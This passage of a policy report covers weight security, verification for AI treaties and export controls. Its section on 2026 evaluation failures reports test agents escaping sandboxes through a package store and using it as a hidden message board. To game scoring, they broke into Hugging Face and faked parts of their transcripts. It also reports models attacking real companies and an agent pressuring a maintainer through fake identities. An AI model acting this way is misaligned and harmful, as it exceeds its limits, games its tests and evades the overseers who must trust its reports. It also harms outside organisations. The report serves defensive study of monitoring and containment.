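| 250 kilobits a second | About a year | 675 million tokens |

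A site that only trains or tests models can therefore manage with a very slow outbound connection. Suppose testers run 10,000 tasks and keep a transcript of 100,000 tokens for each. The transcripts total 4 gigabytes and take about nine hours to send at 1 megabit a second. Sending a copy of the weights at that speed would take three months. Training needs far more data, but nearly all of it enters the site rather than leaving it.

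A site that serves the public is much harder to protect. If it produces a trillion tokens a day, it sends out about 4 terabytes of legitimate data, so its connection must average at least 370 megabits a second. At that speed, sending out a copy of the weights would take six hours. The copy would add only a quarter to a normal day's traffic, so it would be harder to notice than at a test site, where it would be 250 times as large as all the transcripts.

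Distillation is even harder to detect in the traffic. Ten million answers of 1,000 tokens each total 40 gigabytes, which is 1 per cent of what such a site sends in a day. The operator has to monitor customer accounts instead, limit how much each can ask, and investigate those that send long, systematic series of questions.

These figures support putting training and public service in different places. The Abu Dhabi campus would be the difficult kind of site if it served nearly half the world's population, as the UAE's ambassador hopes.

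### Security levels and draft standards

In 2024 Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND proposed five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each level describes the attackers that a system could probably stop. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) summarise them in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*:

- SL1 stops amateurs.
- SL2 stops most professionals who are looking for easy targets.
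- SL3 stops criminal syndicates and insiders.
- SL4 stops most standard operations by the world's most capable hacking organisations, such as the leading intelligence services.
- SL5 stops most of the operations to which those organisations give top priority, although for this level the claim need only be plausible.

The levels gave officials a common way to say how secure a site should be, but auditors also need a list of things to check. IAPS found that no security standard existed specifically for AI data centres. In February 2026, *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommended adding AI requirements to existing standards rather than writing a new one.

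Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) did this a month later in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which adds requirements to NIST's main catalogue of controls. They imagine an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. They want AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, so they started with whatever takes longest, such as buildings and chip design. OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief contributed, though according to the acknowledgements, contributors don't necessarily endorse the result.

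NIST published Guo and Tomlinson's draft in July 2026. It covers the computers, networks and storage inside an AI data centre, but leaves the perimeter, the building and the staff to a separate project. Neither draft is yet a finished standard that an inspector could use, so it would be premature for a government to announce that a site "meets SL5". A site agreement could already set a level as the goal and specify who will judge whether the site has reached it.

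### Building a narrow exit

Thiergart and colleagues propose cutting the whole site off from outside networks. Inside the site, a smaller isolated network called a weight enclave would hold the computers with direct access to the weights. Researchers would work outside the enclave and send in code, which could run only after someone had tested and digitally signed it.

A device on the enclave's outbound line would physically limit how fast data could leave. This limit would work even if an intruder had taken over the computers unnoticed, whereas the intruder might be able to change a limit set in software. The device would also slow a model that tried to copy itself out, which is no longer a purely theoretical worry after the incidents of 2026.

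The operator has to decide how long a theft should take. If a model with one terabyte of weights will lose most of its value within a year, a limit of 250 kilobits a second is about right, because copying the weights out would take about a year. A model a tenth of that size needs a limit ten times lower. The operator can leave more of the limit for useful work by analysing results inside the enclave and sending out only the conclusions. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the method fails if the weights are not much larger than the data that has to leave, which rules it out for the busy public site described above.

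The limit only slows a theft, so someone has to look for one in the meantime. The operator should record how much data leaves, which machine sent it and who approved it. If the test site normally sends 4 gigabytes a week and sends 40 this week, someone should find out why before next week's data goes out.

These measures don't help if a technician can carry out a drive. The operator should number and encrypt every storage device, record its movements as it does for chips, and destroy failed drives on site. A finished model may have to leave legitimately, for example to go to a data centre that serves the public. Thiergart and colleagues propose sending anything too large for the capped line on encrypted drives under guard. The key should travel separately, so that a stolen drive is useless. They also propose banning wireless devices, cameras and microphones from the protected rooms.

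This design makes it difficult to train one model at several sites, because the chips have to exchange large amounts of data throughout the run. Thiergart and colleagues present this problem as an open question and suggest, as a speculative example, that sites could exchange results once a day on drives. Industry is instead moving towards direct connections between sites. Microsoft has linked data centres in different places with dedicated fibre-optic cables so that they can train models together, according to Guo and Tomlinson. If the UAE spreads its campus across the country to protect it from missiles, it will have to choose between fast links for training and tight limits on outgoing data for security.

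### Encryption inside the chip

Operators already encrypt weights on drives and cables, but a chip normally has to decrypt them to use them. With confidential computing, the chip decrypts the weights in memory that the server's other software can't read, then encrypts anything confidential again before passing it on. The chip can also produce a signed statement of what software it is running, so the weights' owner can withhold the decryption key until the statement is satisfactory.

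This protection would be very useful to a company whose model runs in a building that someone else controls, but current products are weakest in that setting. Thiergart and colleagues note that makers of commercial AI chips exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to resist. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory protection also depends partly on the server's main processor. A host state has years of physical access to the hardware and can employ good engineers, so a guest should not rely on this protection alone.

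New chips take years to design, and customers can't add most of these features afterwards. A government that wants them in a site due to open in 2030 would have to start negotiating with chipmakers now.

### Two meters on one cable

Under a site agreement, the guest and the host could each install a meter on the outbound line and compare the totals every day. The meters would record only how much data left the site and when, so the contents could stay encrypted. If the totals disagreed or went over the agreed limit, the line would close until the parties had found the reason. No AI site is known to work this way.

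Meters are less useful at a site that sends out terabytes of legitimate text. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that rechecking the model's answers on a trusted system could lengthen the theft of a one-terabyte model from about a day to more than 200 days. They tested this on models with 3 to 30 billion weights, so the figure for a much larger model is an extrapolation. The method protects the weights but does not prevent distillation, because an imitator uses genuine answers.

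### Protecting what people know

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted the five security levels to know-how. They identified 44 ways it can leak, and the experts they consulted thought even weak attackers could often exploit careless or disloyal staff. Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person only the part of the method they need. One team might know how the company selects its training data and another how it adjusts the model after training, with very few people knowing both.

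The milder versions are ordinary good practice. At the top two levels, a company might have to isolate its teams in shielded buildings and restrict their travel and conversations. It might also need the government's help with vetting. Isolating teams could slow the research it is meant to protect, since researchers learn a lot from colleagues on other projects. A company can reasonably choose a high level for its weights and a lower one for its methods.

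People eventually leave, whatever level the company chooses. Contracts and trade-secret law may discourage them from passing on what they know, but a site agreement cannot guarantee that know-how will stay inside.

### Can outsiders check what the chips computed?

Keeping the weights inside does not show a rival government what the operator has been doing with its chips. Inspectors could find out by reading the code and weights, but then they could also steal them. Scher and Thiergart describe an alternative in which inspectors repeat parts of the work under controlled conditions.

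1. The operator lists every large job, with the number of chips and the hours used. For each stage it adds a digital fingerprint of the code, data and weights. The fingerprint is a short number that changes if anyone alters a single weight, but nobody can work back from it to the weights.
2. The inspectors choose some stages at random.
3. The operator sends the material for those stages to a small data centre that both sides guard. Its computers repeat the work and report only whether the results match, allowing for small rounding differences between chips.
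4. The inspectors add up the computing time that they are satisfied about and compare it with the total that the site's chips could have provided.

A site with 100,000 H100 chips has 72 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If the inspectors can account for 95 per cent of them, 3.6 million remain unexplained. At a realistic 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, those hours could provide about 5 × 10^24 operations.

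A treaty might forbid training runs of more than 10^26 operations. One month's unexplained computing time would provide only a twentieth of what a forbidden run needs, but 19 or 20 months' worth would be enough. The inspectors would have to account for more than 95 per cent of the computing time or carry the unexplained hours forward from month to month. At a site ten times larger, two months' unexplained time would be enough for a forbidden run.

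Inspectors could also test a model on protected chips that run only code both sides have approved, then compare its fingerprint with that of the model in public use. Without this comparison, the operator could submit a harmless model for testing and release a different one.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), assesses several other ways to check large-scale computing. One is a device that intercepts data passing between chips and that both sides have examined. Another is a power sensor to help show whether the declared jobs account for all the work the chips did. Scher and Thiergart also suggest dividing chips into small groups, for example 128 chips each, with slow connections between groups. The chips could still run models that answer users' questions but could not work together efficiently on a large training run.

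| Method | What it could show | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Records made by the chip itself | What code and model the chip ran | Chips that can resist the state that has them |
| Devices that intercept data between chips | Whether the traffic fits the declared job | Suitable devices and a proven way to analyse the data |
| Repeated jobs and power sensors | Whether the declared jobs are genuine and complete | Jointly guarded data centres, sensors and tests for misleading data |
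| Slow links between groups of chips | That the groups can't train a large model together | Little new technology, but inspectors need regular access |
| Mathematical proofs | That an answer came from the declared model | Much greater speed |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Violations that staff know about | No new technology, but the results depend on who talks |

Mathematical proofs known as zero-knowledge proofs would be ideal because they reveal nothing about the weights. Rinberg and colleagues report that proving each token takes hundreds to thousands of seconds for models the size of Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023. Even at 100 seconds a token, proving a 500-token answer would take about 14 hours.

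After interviewing 18 experts, Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every technical problem they identified. But they expect that a determined state could get around checks based on chips and sensors until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart also think most methods need years of research, but they are more optimistic about what inspectors could do with generous access. An agreement signed soon would have to rely mainly on inspectors and information from staff, with technical checks added as they become reliable.

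### The American control on model weights

In January 2025, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS created an export control on the weights of the most advanced closed models, those whose developers have not published the weights. The control applied to models trained with at least 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*. BIS thought no existing model met the conditions but expected the most advanced ones to do so soon.

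The control did not apply to published weights, or to closed models less powerful than the best published one, so its limit could have risen whenever a developer published a better model. This was sensible, because a licence requirement achieves little if anyone can download something better. But it also gave the developers most willing to publish their weights some influence over what everyone else could export without a licence.

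An American company would have needed a licence to send such weights to any country, unless an exception applied. BIS intended to approve applications for 18 close partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, and to refuse most others. The control also covered weights trained abroad on certain American chips. If G42 had trained a large enough closed model in Abu Dhabi on Nvidia chips, it could have needed an American licence to send the model to a third country.

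The control had almost no time to work. Companies did not have to meet most of the rule's requirements until 15 May 2025, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025). BIS announced that same month that it was suspending enforcement, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). The formal repeal in November 2026 therefore changed little in practice, and there is no record to show whether the control would have kept any weights from the recipients it was meant to exclude.

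A licence requirement would have regulated companies that chose to move their own models, for example to a data centre owned by a foreign partner, but it would not have stopped thieves. No American export control now deals specifically with companies transferring their own models, though sanctions or rules on weapons could still apply in particular cases. The January 2025 control did not necessarily cover a model's code, and it did not address imitation of a model through its outputs.

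The replacement rule limits computing power instead, which works well for restricting training but poorly for restricting the use of a finished model. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them can hold a terabyte of weights, and two ordinary eight-chip servers could run a model that size for a small number of users. A company that obtained the weights could stay far below the limit for remote customers from China, which is 757 H100s.

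BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, according to National Law Review, so supporters of a control on weights can still ask for a new one. Meanwhile, BIS could require security for weights as a condition of a chip licence. It already limits who may receive weights trained on some of the chips it lets Chinese companies buy. Its next obvious opportunity to do so in Abu Dhabi is the renewal of G42's approval in April 2027.

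## What did the evaluation failures of 2026 show?

Slow cables and sealed racks help keep a model's weights inside a site, but they do little about what the running model does to computers elsewhere. This gap matters most where testers evaluate new models. To learn the worst a model could do, testers often switch off the filters that block dangerous requests. They also let the model work as an agent, which plans its own steps and runs commands on a computer.

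The version under test can be much more dangerous than the one customers use. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that adding ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could make agents in one hacking test over 100 times less likely to attack computers outside their task.

Between April and July 2026, agents being tested at three organisations reached real companies and people. OpenAI had isolated its agents, but they broke out. Anthropic thought it had isolated its agents, but a contractor's machines were connected to the internet. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had given its agents internet access on purpose.

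### OpenAI's agents break out

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent tries to break into software through a known flaw and retrieve a hidden text called the flag. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, with no direct internet access and no permitted way to contact the other agents. But all the sandboxes could connect to an internal store of software packages, and that store could connect to the internet.

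The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the store to get online, and used the store as a message board. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on dozens of its servers, took passwords and some private data, and downloaded four private collections of code.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research.

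The agents were trying to cheat. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents had already worked out how to produce the flags, but expected the scoring software to check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about that software. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's scoring software made no such check.

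OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier, according to the chronology in OpenAI's technical report:

- **26 May:** Agents reached the internet through the package store. Around that time an internal team saw an agent using the message board and getting forbidden internet access.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.
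- **5 July:** The store had crashed, and responders found that agents had gained administrator access. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed the tests two days later.
- **8 July:** Agents got back onto the internet.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems.
- **19 July:** Another alert led OpenAI to start stopping the ExploitGym runs. It connected them to the break-in the next day and told the public on 21 July.

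OpenAI reacted eight days after its agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, and almost eight weeks after a team had seen the first signs. Its sensors had worked on 27 June, but the leaders who handled the July crash did not know about the message board. OpenAI's blog post says that some early signals "should have" led to an earlier response, while its technical report, published the same day, says they "could have".

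OpenAI has since locked away the weights of the internal model that led the attack and removed the package store from that research environment. It is adding two independent layers of network controls around risky work. It also requires software to monitor the written reasoning of its strongest models whenever they use tools in a test. If responders can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

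OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI had improved the monitoring software after studying this attack, so a new kind of attack would test it better.

### Anthropic's contractor leaves the internet on

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which its Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations.

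The runs used a test environment belonging to Irregular, a contractor. Anthropic told the models in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access. But the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither had noticed.

In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It obtained passwords and gained access to several hundred rows of the company's data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems before the package registry removed it about an hour later. In the remaining run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

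Anthropic found all three incidents on 24 July, a day after it started looking. The earliest dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed anything either.

Spot checks would probably have missed these runs. Only six of the 141,006 runs were bad, so someone reading transcripts at random would have to read about 55,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one of the six. Software therefore has to scan every run. Checking beforehand whether the machines can connect to the internet would be much easier.

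Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on 23 July and promised more continuous monitoring of test transcripts and stricter checks on contractors. It considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. That is fair for the open connection, but less so for the four runs by Opus 4.7, because in all four the model eventually identified the company's system as real in its reasoning and continued the attack. The internal research model stopped once it recognised that its target was real, which is encouraging, though a single run is weak evidence.

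### AISI allows the internet on purpose

AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access, because real attackers have it and AISI wanted to measure what the models could really do. It switched off the developers' filters for the same reason. The agents' task was to break into a simulated network. AISI isolated them from its own systems, and that boundary held, but it relied largely on the models sticking to their task to protect systems elsewhere.

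AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the test's limits. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Most of the actions came from one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, so the totals may exaggerate the difference between the models.

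The actions began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour. This was much faster than at OpenAI or Anthropic, but it depended partly on luck, because the alert came from general security monitoring. An agent using an ordinary connection might have continued for longer.

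OpenAI disclosed its incident four days before AISI's agents started misbehaving. AISI admits that it did not reconsider open internet access quickly enough as models improved. Its staff must now justify that access for each test. AISI is also introducing checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route, and software that can flag or block forbidden actions during a run.

### What must an evaluation site control?

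The three cases suggest a fairly practical list.

| The site needs to control | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Every route out, including shared services | OpenAI's agents got online through the package store |
| Contractors' networks | Irregular's machines were online without Anthropic's knowledge |
| Contact between separate runs | OpenAI's agents shared hacking methods; an AISI agent left accounts and instructions that later agents used |
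| Permitted destinations, if the test needs the internet | AISI's agents could approach members of the public |
| The tasks | Many of OpenAI's tasks were probably impossible, and some of AISI's instructions were wrong |
| The authority to stop a test | OpenAI's on-call staff let ExploitGym continue on 27 June |
| The test records | OpenAI's agents faked small parts of their own transcripts |
| Warnings to victims | Anthropic told the affected organisations three days after finding the incidents, and had still not reached one of them when it went public |

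A connection test before each run would have caught the problem at Irregular, but it would not have been enough at OpenAI, where the route to the internet opened only when agents exploited the flaws in the package store. A safer design would copy the necessary software onto the site in advance and disconnect the store as well.

A limit on how fast data can leave would not have prevented any of these attacks. A connection so slow that copying the weights would take a year can still carry plenty of text, including passwords and commands. An evaluation site therefore has to restrict which computers an agent can contact as well as how much it can send.

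The records need separate protection because investigators depend on them afterwards. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had successfully faked something in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined. The fakes were small experiments, and OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its monitoring software reads. Even so, a site should keep its main log on a machine the agents can't reach.

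Better tasks would reduce cheating but not eliminate it. In some AISI runs, agents went outside the limits even though they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

Isolation can also hide what a model is able to do. A model that could find a useful hacking tool online may look harmless when tested without internet access, and a government might then approve it for release. One compromise is to give agents a copy of selected websites and access to a short list of real addresses that a person has approved. The results would still understate what a model could do with the whole internet, and testers should say so when they publish them.

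### Legal protection for testers

AI companies' terms of use often forbid attempts to make a model produce dangerous material, which outside safety researchers may need to try. A company could close a researcher's account or sue, even if the tests harm nobody.

In March 2024, a group led by Shayne Longpre of MIT and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton proposed that companies offer a safe harbour to people who test their models in good faith. The companies would promise not to sue researchers who followed rules on reporting what they found. They would also promise not to close those researchers' accounts, or at least to let someone independent review any closures. Hundreds of people signed an open letter in support.

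American law only partly protected these researchers. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people under the main computer-crime law for good-faith security research, but it is less clear whether this policy covers getting a chatbot to give dangerous advice. In October 2024 the Library of Congress declined to exempt AI safety research from the ban on bypassing digital locks. Copyright officials thought the researchers' difficulties came mostly from the companies' control of their own platforms, which an exemption would not change.

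If a government wrote a safe harbour into the rules of a protected site, it would have to deal with a problem that the 2024 proposal was not designed for. OpenAI can promise not to sue an evaluator, but it can't give up Hugging Face's right to sue if the evaluator's agent breaks into Hugging Face's systems. The site's rules should therefore protect only evaluators who stay within the agreed boundary, and should require insurance to compensate outsiders who are harmed anyway.

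### Testing without taking the weights away

The developer wants to protect the model's weights, and the evaluator wants to protect the test questions, because a developer who saw them could train the model to pass. They can run the test in a secure room at the site, where the evaluator brings the questions on a locked machine, the model answers inside, and only the results leave. Confidential computing could also hide the questions from the developer, unless the developer tampered with the chips.

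METR's investigation at OpenAI shows how such an arrangement works in practice. The three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. They read about 1,300 transcripts, with help from AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free computing on OpenAI's models.

OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. The report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except in the places marked. Much like the signed page a government gets from a managed-access visit, this statement lets readers know whether the host hid anything important without showing them the secrets.

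OpenAI initially gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which its staff had found by searching for signs of the break-in. This set was too narrow. After the investigators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back and eventually gave them a much fuller set, which a less cooperative company could have withheld.

According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough investigation needs such things as complete transcripts, staff interviews and searches of the training data. Investigators should also be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour. At OpenAI, investigators could not run the main model because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack. That was a sensible precaution, but a secure room would have let them study the model without putting it back on the ordinary research network.

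### Embedded evaluators

Companies have usually invited outsiders to test a model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. The argument is convincing because OpenAI never meant to release the model that led the attack. Apollo evaluates models itself and hoped to do the work it recommended.

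In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the access was to cover training, testing and deployment. Apollo wants developers to make specific safety claims that evaluators can try to disprove, and wants the findings to influence development decisions.

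Anthropic and OpenAI then began negotiating over what evaluators could publish. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". In early October, two unnamed sources told Reuters that both companies were seeking strict control over publication (*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what*). The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

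Anthropic told Reuters that this did not describe all of its talks. It said evaluators it had worked with before would decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major cuts. Those terms would be reasonable if the two sides agreed on what was confidential, but some information, such as the amount of computing used to train a model, is both a trade secret and a clue to how dangerous the model may be.

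Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that METR had started receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Accenture fits this standard awkwardly. Anthropic will pay it directly for its work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture is probably too big to depend on one client, but it has a commercial reason to want Claude to look safe. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they examine.

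Evaluators also need employees to speak frankly. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says his former colleagues are now afraid to speak. A site agreement could prevent some of these disputes by stating in advance what staff may tell and show evaluators.

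On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. OpenAI says the agreements fulfil the White House accord, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September. The accord calls for companies to work with independent auditors or evaluators, which is a much easier commitment to meet than employee-level access.

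OpenAI and Anthropic can still decide which evaluators to invite and when to end their access. A government that grants chips or permits to a protected site could take away that choice by making evaluators' access a condition of the site's status.

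## What would declared AI sites under a treaty look like?

A government can set conditions for its own companies, and for foreign ones that need its chips, but it cannot impose them on a rival state. The United States and China would have to agree to declare their AI sites and admit each other's inspectors. No treaty requires this yet. The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit. It fears that companies will soon build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, and that this would probably lead to human extinction.

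*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to delay superintelligence, possibly for decades. The agreement would ban any training run of more than 10^24 operations. A run of between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. People could keep using models trained before the agreement, but could not retrain them with more than 10^23 operations.

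The agreement's limits are strict enough that they would have forbidden DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model published in 2024 that took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train.

### Sixteen chips

The draft would let people keep up to the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, without monitoring. Any larger group of chips would have to be in a facility that the state had declared. Chips form a group if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they work together on a job. A group with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total would also be over the limit.

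Suppose a university has three servers in a basement, each with eight H100s. The draft rates an H100 at 15,824 TPP.

limit: 16 × 15,824 = 253,184 TPP

university: 24 × 15,824 = 379,776 TPP

The cluster is too big to stay where it is. If the agreement enters into force on 1 March, the government has 120 days, until 29 June, to register the chips and move them into a declared facility. It must announce the move at least 14 days ahead and wait for approval from the coalition's technical body, whose inspectors may watch the move.

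The university would still own the servers, and its researchers could log in from their desks. They could also train small models without asking anyone. At the speed the draft assumes, which is half an H100's top speed on 8-bit numbers, 24 chips take about five days to reach 10^22 operations. Any longer run would need the inspectors' approval.

The university could not get under the limit by moving one server across town, because the draft forbids splitting a cluster for that purpose. If it had only ever owned two servers, it could have kept them in the basement. With newer chips, even one server can exceed the limit, since eight Nvidia B200s come to 288,000 TPP. Scher and colleagues wanted a limit that hobbyists would not cross by accident. Hobbyists probably still wouldn't, but many small companies and university departments would. The American limit for Chinese remote customers, at 12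 million TPP, is about 47 times the draft's limit.

Large data centres could stay where they are, in private hands. They would have to be easy to inspect, for example within 12 hours of an airport with scheduled international flights. If a country had too many sites to monitor, the technical body could make it merge some of them.

### Monitoring, powering down and punishment

Inspectors would continuously check what the chips in a declared facility were doing, using cameras, power sensors and reruns of declared jobs. Military and intelligence sites could rely more on instruments and admit fewer foreigners.

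Where these methods could not give enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would confirm that they stayed off. This rule would let the agreement start before better technology was ready, because it is much easier to tell whether a chip is running than what it is computing. It could also be very expensive, since a site renting out 100,000 H100s at $2 per chip per hour would lose $4.8 million a day.

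The United States and China might be able to block such an order. They would be the first members of the Executive Council, which would govern the coalition, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions. The veto appears to cover a decision to switch off a member's own data centre. A smaller country would have no veto unless the council admitted it as a member.

The coalition would also track new chips from the factory to a declared site, and halt production wherever it could not track them. Most AI chips come from Taiwan, which China claims as its territory, so Taiwan could hardly sign as a state. Scher and colleagues note that Taiwan already accepts international nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States, and suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

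A state that discovered a forbidden training run on its territory would have to stop and report it. Nobody would need to prove what the run was for, because the draft presumes that unauthorised AI development over the limits is aimed at superintelligence. If the state refused, the other members could turn to the agreement's dispute process, then to diplomatic pressure and sanctions. As a last resort, they could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work.

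Scher and colleagues note that gathering chips in declared facilities would make them easier to disable if a member kept violating the agreement. The version of the draft on the If Anyone Builds It website uses "destroy" instead of "disable". A state that declared its sites would therefore also give its rivals a list of targets.

### National sites or joint ones?

Two other kinds of plan would change less about where the chips are, or much more.

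Baker and colleagues would leave data centres in national hands and check them in several ways at once. The checks would cover only work that uses thousands of chips for months, so a university could still run a small cluster in its basement. States could also agree on rules milder than a ban, such as requiring companies to test powerful models for dangerous abilities before releasing them widely.

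Inspectors would have to confirm that declared work matched its description and that no large undeclared work was going on at known or hidden sites. Baker and colleagues think that each of their six methods, if fully developed, could provide evidence on its own. If the methods failed independently, three that each missed half of all violations would together miss only one in eight. But a state that frightened its engineers into silence would defeat both interviews and whistleblower programmes, so those two should not count as fully independent.

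The opposite approach is to put the most powerful computers in a few facilities that several countries run together. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a partnership of the United States, its allies and AI companies that would carry out the largest training runs at highly secured sites. One of his reasons is cost. He estimates that by 2030 a single run could need hundreds of billions of dollars of investment and five gigawatts of power, as much as the whole planned campus in Abu Dhabi.

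Belfield's plan also includes an international agency to check national rules, and an agreement to sell advanced chips only to countries that pass its checks. Agreements with adversaries come last in his plan for the joint project, so China would initially be outside it. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis went further and proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium that would be the only organisation in the world allowed to develop advanced AI.

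| | The institute's draft | Layered checks at national sites | Jointly run facilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the site? | Its present owner, usually a company | Its present owner | The partner states, perhaps with companies |
| Who holds the keys? | The owner, though the Executive Council might get a remote off switch | The owner | The partners, ideally with no one able to unlock the weights alone |
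| What could a party seize if the agreement collapsed? | All the chips on its soil, gathered in known buildings | All the chips on its soil | The building and its chips, if it is the host |
| How long would the technology take? | Inspectors and power-offs could start within months; secure checks inside chips need two to five years of development, then more time to install | Interviews and whistleblower programmes could start soon; the rest needs research, perhaps five years of it on Harack and colleagues' estimate | Guards and split keys exist already, but Belfield expects the institutions to take years or decades |

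Even if a government began now, secure checks inside chips might not be in place until the mid-2030s. A 2024 report by Aarne, Fist and Withers estimated that developing them would take two to five years, and Scher and colleagues saw no significant progress in the following year. Fitting the checks to existing chips might then take another year or two, while replacing the chips might take four.

The risk of seizure is serious in all three plans. Under the institute's draft, a host could expel the inspectors and start work on a forbidden model with 100,000 H100s the same day. At the draft's assumed speed, the chips would complete 10^26 operations, a hundred times the legal limit, in about 12 days, so other states would have little time to respond. Scher and colleagues considered shutting down the chip industry and decommissioning existing chips, which could extend the warning time to a decade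 or more. They rejected this because the world would lose too many of AI's benefits.

The host country could still seize a jointly owned AI site. An American government committee considered the same problem in 1946, when it proposed that an international authority own the world's most dangerous nuclear plants. It wanted to spread the plants among several countries, so that if one country seized those on its soil, others would still have plants of their own. The Soviet Union rejected the version of the plan that the United States took to the United Nations.

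Spreading a joint AI facility across countries would work in a similar way, though it would slow training somewhat. If a host seized the building on its territory, split keys would protect the model's weights, but the host could still use the chips to train its own model.

### How much could a hidden site do?

Scher and colleagues judge how hard it would be to find undeclared sites of different sizes. Their assumed chip speed also determines how long each site would need for a forbidden run. The last column is based on a run of 10^26 operations, which Belfield describes as a common threshold for extra government scrutiny.

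| Hidden H100s | How easy to find | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100 | Starts to get very difficult below this size | 4 months | 32 years |
| 16 | Likely to be a challenge | 2 years | 200 years |

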